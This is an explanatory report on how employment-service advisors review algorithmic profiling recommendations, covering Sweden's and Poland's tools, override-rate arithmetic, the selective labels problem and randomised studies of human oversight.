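# Human review of algorithmic recommendations in public employment services: when an advisor's oversight is meaningful

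## How employment services produce recommendations and what advisors do with them

A public employment service is the state agency that helps unemployed people find work and employers find staff. It passes on vacancies, gives careers advice and decides who gets a place on labour market programmes, which range from job-search coaching to vocational courses. Private recruitment firms do some of this too, but Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI*, stress that a public service works under a legal mandate and democratic oversight, so equal treatment is one of its duties.

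Some public employment services have used statistical models to help with decisions since the early 1990s, and lately they have turned to machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in past records without anyone specifying them. Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, note that an official still makes the final decision and is responsible for it. This official, the advisor, meets the jobseeker, looks at the system's recommendation, and then follows or overrides it.

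Advisors' work varies by country. German advisors interview a new jobseeker for an hour and then have to use their own judgement to class the person as easy or hard to integrate. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) describes a narrower role in Sweden. Advisors at the central offices of the Swedish service, Arbetsförmedlingen, hold a remote meeting, assess the jobseeker's prospects, decide on a programme and draw up an activity plan. Private firms do the coaching, and a separate unit monitors whether people are really looking for work.

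The decision affects both the support jobseekers get and what they are required to do. People in Sweden must register before they can apply for unemployment insurance. Registered jobseekers who are not assigned a programme search largely on their own, with online tools, while those who are assigned one must take part. They may object, and the advisor must consider their reasons, but if the advisor keeps the assignment and the jobseeker still refuses, the monitoring unit decides whether to impose a sanction. According to *Arbetsförmedlingens arbete med platsanvisningar och platsförslag* (2025), a report by IAF, the Swedish inspectorate for unemployment insurance, jobseekers must also apply for a vacancy if the service refers them to it, and the service uses these referrals to check that people are available for work.

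### Profiling, targeting and vacancy matching

Imagine a cook of 52 who registers in the week her restaurant closes. A system might make three quite different predictions about her.

Profiling predicts how likely a jobseeker is to find work, or how long it will take, usually assuming she gets no extra help. If her chances look poor, an advisor can see her early instead of waiting a year to find out. Körtner and Bonoli report that most services predict long-term unemployment, with a threshold between 6 and 26 months, most often 12. The usual model is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the jobseeker's characteristics into a probability.

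Targeting predicts which programme would help a jobseeker most. The system forecasts her chance of finding work after a computer course, after a work placement, and after neither, then recommends the option with the largest predicted gain. Nobody can observe the same person in all three situations, so the designers have to estimate the missing outcomes from other people. Canada, the United States and Switzerland each built an early targeting system and later dropped it, while Germany kept its own only to evaluate programmes. In Canada, the models often recommended the same programme for most clients, and changing the model changed the recommendations greatly. To have enough data, designers also grouped programmes into broad categories such as "computer training", but advisors want to know which specific course would help.

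Vacancy matching scores and ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, or jobseekers for a vacancy. The cook might get a list with a school canteen job at the top and, further down, a food production job she would never have searched for. The Flemish employment service worked with a private company to develop JobNet, which estimates the probability of a match from keywords in jobseekers' profiles and vacancy texts. Körtner and Bonoli surveyed the field in 2021 and found few matching projects in public services, possibly because private job sites had taken over much of the work.

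### The Swedish tool, from registration to decision

The profiling tool that Sweden used in 2022 is unusually well documented, because Rambjer had the employment service's records of every profiling from early 2020 to the end of 2022, along with internal documents and interviews with staff. The service introduced the tool in 2020, during budget cuts, office closures and a rise in long-term unemployment. The tool was meant to steer how many jobseekers, and which ones, received coaching from private firms.

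The jobseeker registers online on the first day of unemployment and enters age, gender, country of birth, any disability, education, the occupation they want, their experience in it and the hours they are looking for. The system adds the service's own records of earlier registrations and programmes, as well as data on the jobseeker's postcode: the unemployment rate, median income, level of schooling, types of household and share of residents with non-European citizenship. It uses 26 inputs in total.

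From these the model calculates two probabilities and adds them up:

score = P(full-time work within six months) + P(part-time work within six months)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means better prospects. Rambjer warns against reading it as a probability. Adding two probabilities gives the probability of "one or the other" only if the two events never both happen, and many people take, say, a part-time job in March and a full-time one in May.

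A cutoff then turns the score into one of three categories. Independent search means looking for work mostly alone. Job search assistance means coaching, interview practice and job leads from a private firm. Intensive support covers training, language courses and referral to a local office for a closer look. The cutoff depends on how long the person has been out of work, and the service changed the rule on 8 September 2022. Before then, the cutoff was 0.2 for everyone up to 250 days of unemployment. After the change, it stayed at 0.2 only up to 180 days and then rose with each further stretch of unemployment. A score below 0.2 always led to intensive support.

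Suppose someone scores 0.35 under the September rule. On day 100, the recommendation is independent search. Some time after day 180, the cutoff rises above 0.35, and the same score now leads to a recommendation of job search assistance. Certain groups with weak ties to the labour market, such as young people with long spells of unemployment, had more generous cutoffs. For some jobseekers close to a cutoff, the service chose the category at random to evaluate the coaching. About nine recommendations in ten were for independent search, by a count from Rambjer's figures.

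The system also used the score to sort people within job search assistance into three finer bands. The private firm earned more for those with lower scores, so that it would not concentrate on the easy cases.

The advisor saw only the category, not these numbers. The first meeting normally took place within two weeks of registration. Before or during it, the jobseeker answered eleven standard questions, including how many jobs they planned to apply for that month, whether they had health problems and whether they expected to be working or studying within three months. If something new came up, the advisor could correct the inputs and run the model again, which changed the recommendation in 5% of the profilings at first meetings. The advisor then made a decision based on an overall view of the person's chances and how a programme might help them. Moving someone into job search assistance against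 the recommendation required a committee's approval. Advisors overrode about 13.5% of recommendations.

Jobseekers usually had not met this advisor before. They picked a free time slot, the booking system assigned whichever advisor was available, and they got a different one at the next meeting. Researchers like this arrangement because it comes close to a random experiment, but jobseekers like it less. Camilla Landström, who is unemployed in Skellefteå, complains in Arbetet's newspaper report *Fler fysiska möten på Arbetsförmedlingen* (2026) that she has had countless advisors and has to explain her situation again each time.

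### How accurate it was, and what replaced it

Rambjer reports that, by the service's own figures, the tool classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

Whether the 11-point gap is impressive depends on what "random" means. If it means guessing each outcome as often as it actually occurs, then 57% implies a split of about 69 to 31 (0.69² + 0.31² ≈ 0.57), and always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 69% of the time without a model. This reading of the baseline is a conjecture, not a reported result. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure for a tool that ranks people, because a ranking can be useful even when yes-or-no guesses are poor. The service considers its figures conservative because it did not adjust for the help that jobseekers received.

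The model's input data was weak. The developers could use only variables from a single database, and they could not verify what jobseekers had entered. Because the model had few facts about individuals, it relied heavily on postcode data, which limited how well it could distinguish between people from the same area. It might have rated our cook about the same as a neighbour with a much better chance of finding work.

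The outcome data were also faulty. When staff checked case files by hand, 20 to 25% of the files recorded a good outcome, either a job or full-time studies, that nobody had entered in the registers. The developers trained the model on data from those registers, so the training data counted many people who had found work as people who had not. If these gaps were equally common among all jobseekers, the scores would all be too low, and a lower cutoff could compensate. But if some groups more often leave without telling the service why, the ranking will also be wrong, and changing the cutoff will not correct it.

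After several critical reviews, including one by its own internal auditors, the service replaced the model in April 2023. Arbetsförmedlingen (2023) describes the successor as a survival model, which tracks how the chance of an event changes over time. Time registered as unemployed is now an input, whereas before it only moved the cutoff. The developers also tried to measure each person's chances without any programme. The service reports that the forecasts are well calibrated, so that about 40% of people with a 40% forecast, for example, find work. It reports the same, with small exceptions, for the subgroups it could check. According to Rambjer, reported accuracy rose to 74.9%, the training data now cover all registered jobseekers instead of only new ones, and the advisor gets a ranked list of the factors that weighed most in the prediction.

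This was still the current version when Rambjer wrote in October 2025. In March 2026 the service reorganised, dividing jobseekers into those very close to the labour market, those close to it and those who need extra support. It promised the last group more in-person meetings. Tove Elvelid, who heads that support, told Arbetet that the service risks missing a lot if it meets people only digitally.

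### Where a recommendation can go wrong

An advisor who suspects a recommendation may be dealing with any of four faults, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest problem is faulty input, for example when a jobseeker ticks the wrong occupation or leaves out a disability. A conversation can reveal the mistake, and in Sweden the advisor could then correct the entry and rerun the model.

Prediction error remains even when every entry is correct. The model has no data on the cook's former colleague who is about to open a café, or on how the cook comes across in an interview. In Rambjer's framework, advisors have this kind of private information about a jobseeker's motivation, effort, search skills and wishes. It may improve the forecast, but it may also mislead, because advisors differ in how well they elicit and judge it.

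The recommendation also depends on the cutoff, which the service sets partly according to how many places it wants to fill. Before the September change, a jobseeker with a score just above 0.2 on day 200 was certain to be recommended for independent search. Under the new rule, the cutoff had already begun to rise by day 200, so the same score no longer guaranteed independent search, although neither the jobseeker nor the model had changed. An advisor who sees only the category can hardly allow for the effect of the cutoff, because a person just below it looks the same as a person far below it.

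The fourth fault is that the tool predicts something other than what the policy is meant to achieve, which better data do not fix. In *Uppdrag med anledning av en reformerad arbetsmarknadspolitisk verksamhet*, the Swedish government told the service to make its assessments accurate and uniform and to consider each jobseeker for the full range of programmes. The 2022 tool predicted who would find work within six months, which is useful to know but does not determine who should get a programme.

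A person's risk of unemployment is their chance of not finding work without a programme. The benefit of a programme is how much it raises their chance of finding work. Profiling estimates only the risk. Suppose Anna has a 15% chance of finding work without a course and 18% with one, while Bo has a 45% chance without the course and 60% with it. Anna's risk is much higher (85% against 55%), but Bo gains five times as much from the course (15 percentage points against 3). If the course has one place left, a profiling tool ranks Anna first, although a service that wants as many people as possible in work would choose Bo.

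Neither choice is silly. Rambjer writes the policymaker's payoff from giving someone a place as

α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)(y₁ − y₀)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on helping those at greatest risk. With α = 1 only need counts, and with α = 0 only the effect on employment does. For Anna and Bo the balance tips at α ≈ 0.29: above that Anna gets the place, below it Bo does. A government that cares even moderately about need will side with the profiling tool in this case.

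Rambjer also proves when the conflict disappears. If both aims carry some weight, ranking people by risk gives the best result at every possible cutoff only if the programme's benefit falls steadily as a person's chances of finding work without help rise. In some fields, a condition like this holds almost by definition. Detention before trial prevents the most offences among the defendants most likely to offend, so a court that cares only about preventing offences needs to know only the risk. For unemployment, whether the condition holds is an open empirical question. Earlier studies tend to find larger effects among people at higher risk, which supports profiling, but they compare coarse groups, such as people above and below the median, and group averages do not guarantee how any two individuals rank. Problems are likely to arise in marginal cases.

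The obvious answer is targeting, which means predicting benefit directly. Arbetsförmedlingen intended for 2024 to 2026 to make it possible to recommend programmes by their expected effect. *Investeringar*, its later account of its investments, still lists more precise assessment of needs and planning of support among the goals. Körtner and Bonoli point out that if all the programmes on offer have only moderate effects, even a perfect choice among them cannot achieve much.

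### Who uses such tools

A 2019 OECD survey found that about a third of OECD countries used statistical profiling. Some others, such as Norway and Poland, sorted jobseekers by fixed rules on things like age and education, while countries such as Estonia and Germany left profiling to the advisor. Papers from 2025 still rely on the one-third figure, so any account of 2025 and 2026 has to combine news of a few countries with older reports on the rest.

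| Place | System | Kind | Latest information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Assessment tool for the coaching service Rusta och matcha | Profiling | In use in October 2025 (Rambjer) |
| Germany | AI tool to support job placement | Vacancy matching | Prototype in 2025 (Bauer and colleagues) |
| Flanders | Risk model; JobNet | Profiling; vacancy matching | Both reported in 2021 (Körtner and Bonoli) |
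| Australia | Job Seeker Classification Instrument | Profiling | Statistical profiling in the 2019 survey (Bauer and colleagues) |
| United States | Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services | Profiling | Statistical profiling in the 2019 survey (Bauer and colleagues) |
| New Zealand | Service Effectiveness Model | Targeting | Recently introduced in 2021 (Körtner and Bonoli) |

In 2021, France and Slovenia were developing systems based on neural networks. The systematic review *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (2024) found that conventional statistical profiling was still the leading method, though some countries were starting to introduce AI models. It also found that academics and civil rights groups commonly criticized profiling because jobseekers have difficulty rejecting a score and the design of some systems leaves advisors little room to depart from it.

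In Sweden that criticism has reached the regulator. Omni's *Arbetsförmedlingens AI-system ska granskas* reports that the data protection authority, IMY, has opened a review of the tool, after the newspaper Aftonbladet reported descriptions of it as a black box. IMY wants to know which personal data the service uses, what it tells jobseekers and whether the system in effect takes the decisions itself. According to Dagens PS's *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas*, the inspectors planned to have the service demonstrate the tool live and then to interview the advisors who use it every day. Formally, an advisor decides every case, but the inspectors want to know whether a real human assessment takes place. Any service that has advisors review a model's output faces the same question about what that review adds.

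## How to tell substantive review from nominal review

Nominal review exists on paper but does not change decisions. In substantive review, the advisor can and does change recommendations, more often when the recommendations are wrong. There is no agreed way to measure the difference. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats setting a clear standard for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem. Three tests, each harder to pass than the last, cover most of what people mean by "effective" oversight.

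To pass the influence test, advisors have to change at least some decisions. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines that set this minimum. Under those guidelines, routinely applying a profile without affecting the result does not count as human involvement.

To pass the accuracy test, advisors have to change wrong recommendations more often than right ones. An advisor who changed recommendations at random could influence many decisions but would fail this test.

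A review must leave jobseekers better off to pass the outcome test. A presentation published by the Council of Europe likewise defines effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Accurate advisors can still fail this test, because choosing the right people for coaching makes little difference if the coaching helps no one.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Take a choice between two options, coaching and independent search. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations that advisors override) and f the false override rate (the share of correct recommendations that they override). Then

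override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The second formula works only when there are two options, because overriding a wrong recommendation then always produces the right decision, and overriding a right one always produces an error. With three categories, as in Sweden, an advisor can also replace one wrong category with another.

Without review the error rate is e. Review therefore reduces errors only if

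e·d > (1 − e)·f

which means that advisors must remove more errors than they introduce, or, put differently, that more than half of their overrides must be right.

Now imagine two offices with 1,000 jobseekers each and the same tool, which gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong (e = 0.2).

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (d) | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| False override rate (f) | 0.0875 | 0.025 |
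| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 70 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Override rate | 13% | 13% |
| Errors after review | 210 | 110 |

Review removes nearly half the errors in the south office but adds ten errors in the north office. Both offices have an override rate close to the 13.5% that Rambjer found in Sweden, so a manager who looks only at that rate cannot tell the offices apart.

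The north office passes the accuracy test, since its advisors override wrong recommendations (d) at more than three times the rate of right ones (f). This isn't enough, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones four to one, so d has to be more than four times f for review to correct more errors than it introduces. The threshold rises as the tool becomes more accurate. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong, d would have to be more than 19 times f.

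This comparison counts every error equally, which a service may not want to do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) allows different weights for the two kinds of error, which here are coaching someone who doesn't need it and missing someone who does. Suppose the north office's 60 good overrides all gave coaching to people who needed it, and its 70 bad ones all gave coaching to people who would have managed alone. If a wasted place is half as bad as a missed jobseeker, the overrides did more good than harm, by 60 − (70 × 0.5) = 25. Whether the office's review is any good then depends on a weight that the service or the government has to choose.

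It also helps to separate how well advisors can spot errors from how readily they override. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, like that of a radar operator who has to pick out aircraft from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who disagree with an AI's advice, with separate rates for accepting correct and incorrect advice. The usual index of ability is

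sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area below it. The north office scores 0.83 and the south office 2.09.

In the standard model, which assumes that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong recommendations, the north office's best policy with its advisors' current ability is to override only about 36 cases, 21 of them rightly. This would leave 194 errors instead of 210. Telling the advisors to override more often would therefore make matters worse. Even the best policy gains almost nothing over having no review, so the advisors need to get better at recognising errors.

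### What a very low override rate reveals

The override rate does carry some information at the bottom of its range. In the formula above, (1 − e)·f cannot be negative, so e·d cannot exceed the override rate. Dividing by e gives

d ≤ (override rate) / e

If 20% of recommendations are wrong and advisors override 1% of all recommendations, they catch at most 5% of the errors, even if every override is right. This makes the very low override rate in Poland informative in a way that a 13% rate is not, because a 13% rate only limits the detection rate to 65%, and both invented offices are well below that limit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software development, concludes for the extreme case that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it.

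The bound is only as accurate as the estimate of e. If the 32% of outcomes that Sweden's 2022 tool misclassified are treated as wrong recommendations, advisors there caught at most 42% of them (0.135 / 0.32). This figure is rough because a cutoff lies between forecast and recommendation, so an incorrect forecast is not quite the same as a wrong recommendation.

A low override rate also doesn't show why errors get through. Advisors may lack the time or the power to object, or they may be like those in the north office, who can't tell which recommendations are wrong and so would do best to override fewer than 4% of cases.

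If advisors override more recommendations than the tool gets wrong, they must be overriding some correct ones. For example, if they override 30% of recommendations and only 20% are wrong, they override a correct recommendation in at least 10% of all cases. Frequent overrides may also mean the tool is bad. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

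The same checklist gives error detection rate and override frequency as separate examples of oversight indicators. A service that knows both, along with the share of recommendations that are wrong (e), can calculate the false override rate as (override rate − e·d) / (1 − e), where d is the error detection rate. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. The log is useful, but on its own it shows only the override rate and the reasons advisors give.

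### Why nobody can simply count the errors

Suppose the system recommends independent search for the cook from the closed restaurant, but her advisor overrides it and sends her to coaching. Four months later she has a job. If she would have found it just as fast without coaching, the override wasn't right, but nobody can observe how long she would have taken on her own.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. Ben-Michael and colleagues illustrate it with bail. When a judge requires an arrestee to deposit money for release, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released without the deposit. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are seen only in cases the agency chose to investigate. Past decisions therefore also shape the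 records that designers use to train and check their tools, a problem that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes as pervasive well beyond criminal justice.

An employment service can track everyone's later employment, but only under the programme each person received, so comparing recommendations with those outcomes can be badly misleading. If the tool correctly identifies someone as unlikely to find work without help, and coaching then gets her a job, the correct prediction will appear in the statistics as a false alarm.

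It is hard even to define a wrong recommendation. Some people would find work with or without a given programme, some in neither case, some only with it, and perhaps a few only without it, because they would miss a good vacancy while on a course. If the aim is to get as many people as possible into work, only those who need the programme to find a job should get it. Identifying them requires knowing what would happen to the same person both with and without the programme. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that such quantities can't be determined without further assumptions, for example that the intervention never makes anyone's outcome worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid the difficulty by judging decisions only against what would happen without the intervention. This suits a tool that predicts risk, but it can't distinguish Anna, who barely gains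 from a course, from someone with equally poor prospects who would gain a lot.

### Planted errors and an accidental test

The service can get around this problem by testing advisors on cases where the right answer is already known. It takes invented or closed cases, replaces some of the recommendations with wrong ones, mixes the cases into the advisors' queue and counts how many of the wrong recommendations they override. Some cases must keep correct recommendations, or an office that overrode everything would get a perfect score.

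*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows how to build such cases carefully. Its 19 tasks use real restaurant reviews, and each recommendation names either the best option or one that violates exactly one of the user's criteria. The review that exposes the violation is always shown, so overseers who miss it had the information they needed. The overseers there were language models, but the method would work with advisors too. For example, a service could plant a case in which the jobseeker's file mentions a serious disability but the recommendation was calculated as if she had none.

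The EDPS recommends regular exercises of this kind, provided they harm nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. It also suggests testing staff without the system and auditing a sample of past decisions, for example 10%.

Planted errors measure d and f directly, but only for the kinds of error the service thought to plant. The service can enter a wrong occupation, but it can't plant a genuine prediction error in a live case, because nobody knows at the time of the decision which forecasts will fail. Small tests are also imprecise. If advisors catch 15 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 30%, give or take about 13 percentage points. Advisors who know that a test is under way may also check more carefully than usual.

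Allegheny County in Pennsylvania unintentionally ran a similar test on live cases. Workers on its child-protection hotline decide which calls to "screen in", or investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that predicted risk from administrative records and displayed a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18 on this scale, the tool flagged the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered a software fault. Live database queries had returned zeros for some inputs, so the tool had shown many scores that were too high or too low.

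De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used data up to December 2017 to recalculate the scores that workers should have seen and compare them with the scores shown on screen. They counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, which can be checked without knowing what would have happened to the child. The study therefore covers only errors caused by faulty inputs, and not correctly calculated scores that were bad forecasts.

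Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. If they had followed only the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. More than half of the underestimated cases they screened in led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that band. The gap was smaller for mandatory screen-in flags, where workers overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of those the tool had raised by mistake.

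The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, published a fuller analysis in 2022, again titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It uses a different sample, so its percentages don't match the earlier ones. It covers 12,680 calls before the tool was introduced and 10,946 after, and adjusts for the month, the individual worker and the type of allegation. By a count from its tables, the displayed score was exactly right in only 22% of the later cases, though most errors were small. The tool failed to flag 1,958 of the 2,849 cases that should have had a mandatory flag, yet workers screened in these cases about as often as the flagged ones.

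Among cases with the same true score, the odds that a worker would investigate were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Workers investigated these cases more often despite the lower score, probably because the errors weren't random and the underestimated cases were riskier. Once workers had screened them in, their odds of leading to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high. The study is therefore good evidence that workers noticed danger the score had missed. It can't show how much a wrong score influenced them, because it has no comparison group of equally risky cases with correct scores.

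Evidence for errors in the other direction is much weaker, because the tool wrongly flagged only 41 cases. Workers appeared to investigate these more often than similar unflagged cases, and the investigations less often led to anything. Fogliato and colleagues see a hint of automation bias, meaning workers gave the flag too much weight, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

This evidence comes from a different service with an older tool, and its workers had some advantages. They knew what the caller had said and could open the records that the tool had misread. Many had also learned the job before scores were introduced. The researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well, and an employment service should consider the same question once most of its advisors have never worked without algorithmic recommendations.

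### Withholding the recommendation at random

A service can also calculate a recommendation for everyone but show it to the advisor in only a random subset of cases. Any systematic difference between the two groups must then come from showing the recommendation.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit, and saw a risk assessment for a random subset of arrestees. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and in about 25% when it was visible, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. Similarly, an employment advisor who follows 87% of recommendations may have reached the same view independently in most of those cases.

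Such a trial can measure how the tool changes the number of people who face bail needlessly, even though nobody can observe who they are. Suppose 70 of every 100 arrestees would stay out of trouble if released without a deposit. Because of the random split, this number is about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 50 of those 70 without the tool and 55 with it, the number who face bail needlessly falls from 20 to 15. The true number isn't known, but it cancels out, so the improvement is five whatever it is. The other kind of error, releasing someone who then offends, is visible in the records. In Dane County, showing the tool didn't change the judge's error rate.

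This comparison evaluates the tool, though. Evaluating the review requires comparing the human who sees the tool's recommendation with the tool deciding alone, and no arrestee's case was decided by the tool alone. The data therefore give only a range of possible differences. That range can still be narrow enough to show which makes fewer errors, and Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the tool alone would have made more errors than the judge for missed court dates and new violent crime. So the tool did not measurably improve the judge's decisions, but the county was still better off with the judge than with the tool alone.

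Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used random assignment to test whether access to a risk score affected children's outcomes. In their trial (N = 4,681), teams of child-protection workers in a US county could consult the score for a random set of reported families and decided freely whom to investigate. They looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions. The tool predicted foster care placement, but the researchers measured harm with hospital records, which neither the workers nor the tool produced. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, with no change in the overall rate of investigation.

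The teams with the score didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have used it to think about who would benefit from a visit, so an audit of how often they followed the score would have missed the improvement. Here too, law and practice ruled out a group in which the tool decided alone. The claim that people with the tool did better than the tool alone rests on estimates of what the tool would have done, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the fall in injuries. Researchers have also run trials with employment advisors, including one in the Swiss canton of Fribourg.

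### Random allocation of cases to advisors

A service that won't hide recommendations can still learn from differences between its advisors if it assigns jobseekers to them at random. Suppose one advisor overrides 10 of every 100 recommendations for independent search and sends those people to coaching, while a colleague overrides 20. With enough cases, the two groups of jobseekers should be alike on average. If the colleague's group has one more person per hundred in work a year later, the ten extra overrides produced one extra job.

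*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses this logic to estimate outcomes that individual decisions leave unobserved, and describes earlier applications to bail and immigration detention. The estimate applies to the cases on which advisors differ, so it reveals little about jobseekers whom every advisor, or no advisor, would send to coaching. It also assumes that the advisors differ in no other way that affects jobseekers' outcomes. If the advisor who overrides more also gives better advice on applications, the estimated effect of the overrides will include jobs that came from the advice.

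Sweden's booking system is close enough to such a lottery that researchers can estimate how people would have fared under the opposite decision.

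## The advisor's power to disagree and what disagreeing costs

An advisor who notices a wrong recommendation will correct it only if she has the authority to change it and the change is worth the trouble it causes her. Employment services differ widely on both points. Some allocate places by score, and nobody in the office can alter the result. In others, the advisor must give a reason or get approval to change the recommendation. A few services have planned tools that advisors could ignore altogether.

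### From automatic referral to optional advice

The United States largely leaves advisors out of deciding which claimants to refer to services. Under Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services (WPRS), which started nationwide in 1994, states predict how likely each new claimant is to use up their unemployment benefit. The system ranks claimants by that probability and refers them from the top of the list until the places run out. If there are 40 places, the claimant ranked 41st is not referred, whatever an advisor thinks of her chances.

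*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) sets out what a service gains and loses by restricting advisors' discretion. With less discretion, offices treat similar people alike, advisors don't have to haggle with clients who want a place on a programme or want to get out of one, and the government is more likely to get the policy it chose. When researchers asked Swiss advisors about their main goal for low-skilled jobseekers, around 40% named improving the client's personal situation, which Swiss unemployment insurance law gives no weight. Only 25% named a rapid return to work, which the law puts first.

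On the other hand, automatic referral makes no use of what advisors learn in conversation about someone's motivation or attitude to work, which a database can record only crudely. Advisors may also lose interest in their job if they feel subordinate to a computer. Evaluations of WPRS don't settle whether these drawbacks outweigh the advantages. One estimated that the system shortened benefit receipt by up to half a week, and another found a reduction of 2.2 weeks using random assignment in Kentucky. Neither compared the automatic list with one that advisors could amend.

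Canada planned the opposite arrangement. Its targeting system, the Service and Outcome Measurement System (SOMS), was to give advisors estimates of how each service would affect a client and leave them full discretion. Canada developed it between 1994 and 1999 but never used it, partly because of worries about data security and partly because advisors saw it as a threat to their jobs and resisted it. A coming reorganisation of the ministry added to their fear. Promising staff discretion evidently does not reassure them if they expect their employer to withdraw it later. In 2002 the SOMS database no longer existed.

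The US state of Georgia got slightly further with its Frontline Decision Support System. One part supported job search, and another recommended services by finding the sequence of activities that had most often led to work for people with a similar background. Georgia tested it in two career centres and dropped it soon afterwards without measuring its effect. This was probably because a recession had brought a flood of benefit claims, a change of mainframe computer had slowed down simple tasks, and the official who championed the project had left for a federal post, rather than because advisors had discretion.

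When recommendations are optional, an advisor can use everything she knows, but she has no reason to consult them. Behncke and colleagues argue that without incentives, advisors may ignore or even sabotage a system, while tight restrictions waste their knowledge and reduce their motivation. A default that advisors can change with some difficulty seems to avoid both problems, because it keeps ordinary cases uniform and allows for exceptions. Whether it works depends on how hard the default is to change, and Poland is the best-documented case where changing it was too hard.

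### Poland's three profiles

Poland had more than two million registered unemployed in 2012, when its labour ministry began to design a profiling system. Local governments ran the employment offices, so the ministry couldn't tell them whom to help. The law named priority groups, but these covered about 90% of the unemployed. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reconstructs from internal documents and interviews how the ministry used an algorithm to regain some control. From 2014, every office had to use it.

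The advisor worked through 24 questions on a computer. The software used existing records to answer eight of them, such as those on age, sex, education and length of unemployment. The advisor asked the other 16 as open questions and ticked the answers that fitted best. Jobseekers did not see the list of possible answers, because the ministry feared that they would use it to get help they weren't entitled to.

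Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability". According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the maximum total was 155, and a total above 22 put someone in profile II and one above 59 in profile III. Women got one point for being women, and people who had registered mainly for health insurance got four.

| Profile | Meant for | Help available | Longest action plan |
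|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work by themselves | Job placement, plus other services if the office thought them justified | 180 days |
| II | People who needed support | Every form of help in the law | 540 days |
| III | People far from the labour market | Special programmes and outsourced services, which offices seldom had | 720 days |

This was profiling only in a loose sense, because the formula did not estimate anyone's chances of finding work. The ministry tested versions on pilot data until one divided the unemployed roughly 20–60–20 between the three profiles. In 2015 it quietly changed the target to 15–70–15, and expected this to affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. Since there was no forecast to check, an advisor could only ask whether the profile suited the person's needs. That was the standard in the statute, but the ministry had chosen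 the cutoffs to produce its target split.

Sources differ on the actual share of people in each profile. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, puts profile II at about 80% on average. In AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the researcher Jędrzej Niklas gives 2 to 5% for profile I, two thirds for profile II and around 30% for profile III. Flaszyńska's data also show that profile I shrank and profile III grew over the years, while profile II had a single large rise, in 2015. She attributes these shifts to the economic recovery, which left offices with the people who were hardest to place. The new target seems a likelier cause of the 2015 rise.

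Profile III mattered most to jobseekers because it closed off the regular programmes to an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. Referrals to work placements made up 9.9% of all the help offices gave in profile II but only 0.8% in profile III. Some people still wanted to be in profile III because they could keep their free health insurance without having to look for work. In the first half of 2019, 41% of newly registered jobseekers had registered mainly for the insurance.

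The law also tied help to profiles so rigidly that an advisor couldn't offer an ordinary training course to someone in profile III. If our cook was assigned to profile III and needed a course, her advisor had to change the profile first.

### How often advisors changed a profile

Rejecting the result was technically easy. The advisor could choose another profile in the software, but she had to type in a justification, which accepting the result did not require. She also saw a message, highlighted in green, that the system registered every change, and the ministry could check the records. In its handbook, the ministry told advisors that they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a jobseeker's attitude and his answers. But advisors might more often have had reason to distrust the questionnaire than the jobseeker.

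Jobseekers could not appeal against their profile, and some didn't know they had one. The profiling regulation of May 2014, *rozporzadzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego*, did let an office set a new profile if the person's situation changed during the action plan and either side thought this justified it. The rule could help someone who fell ill, but it offered little to someone the questionnaire had misjudged on the first day.

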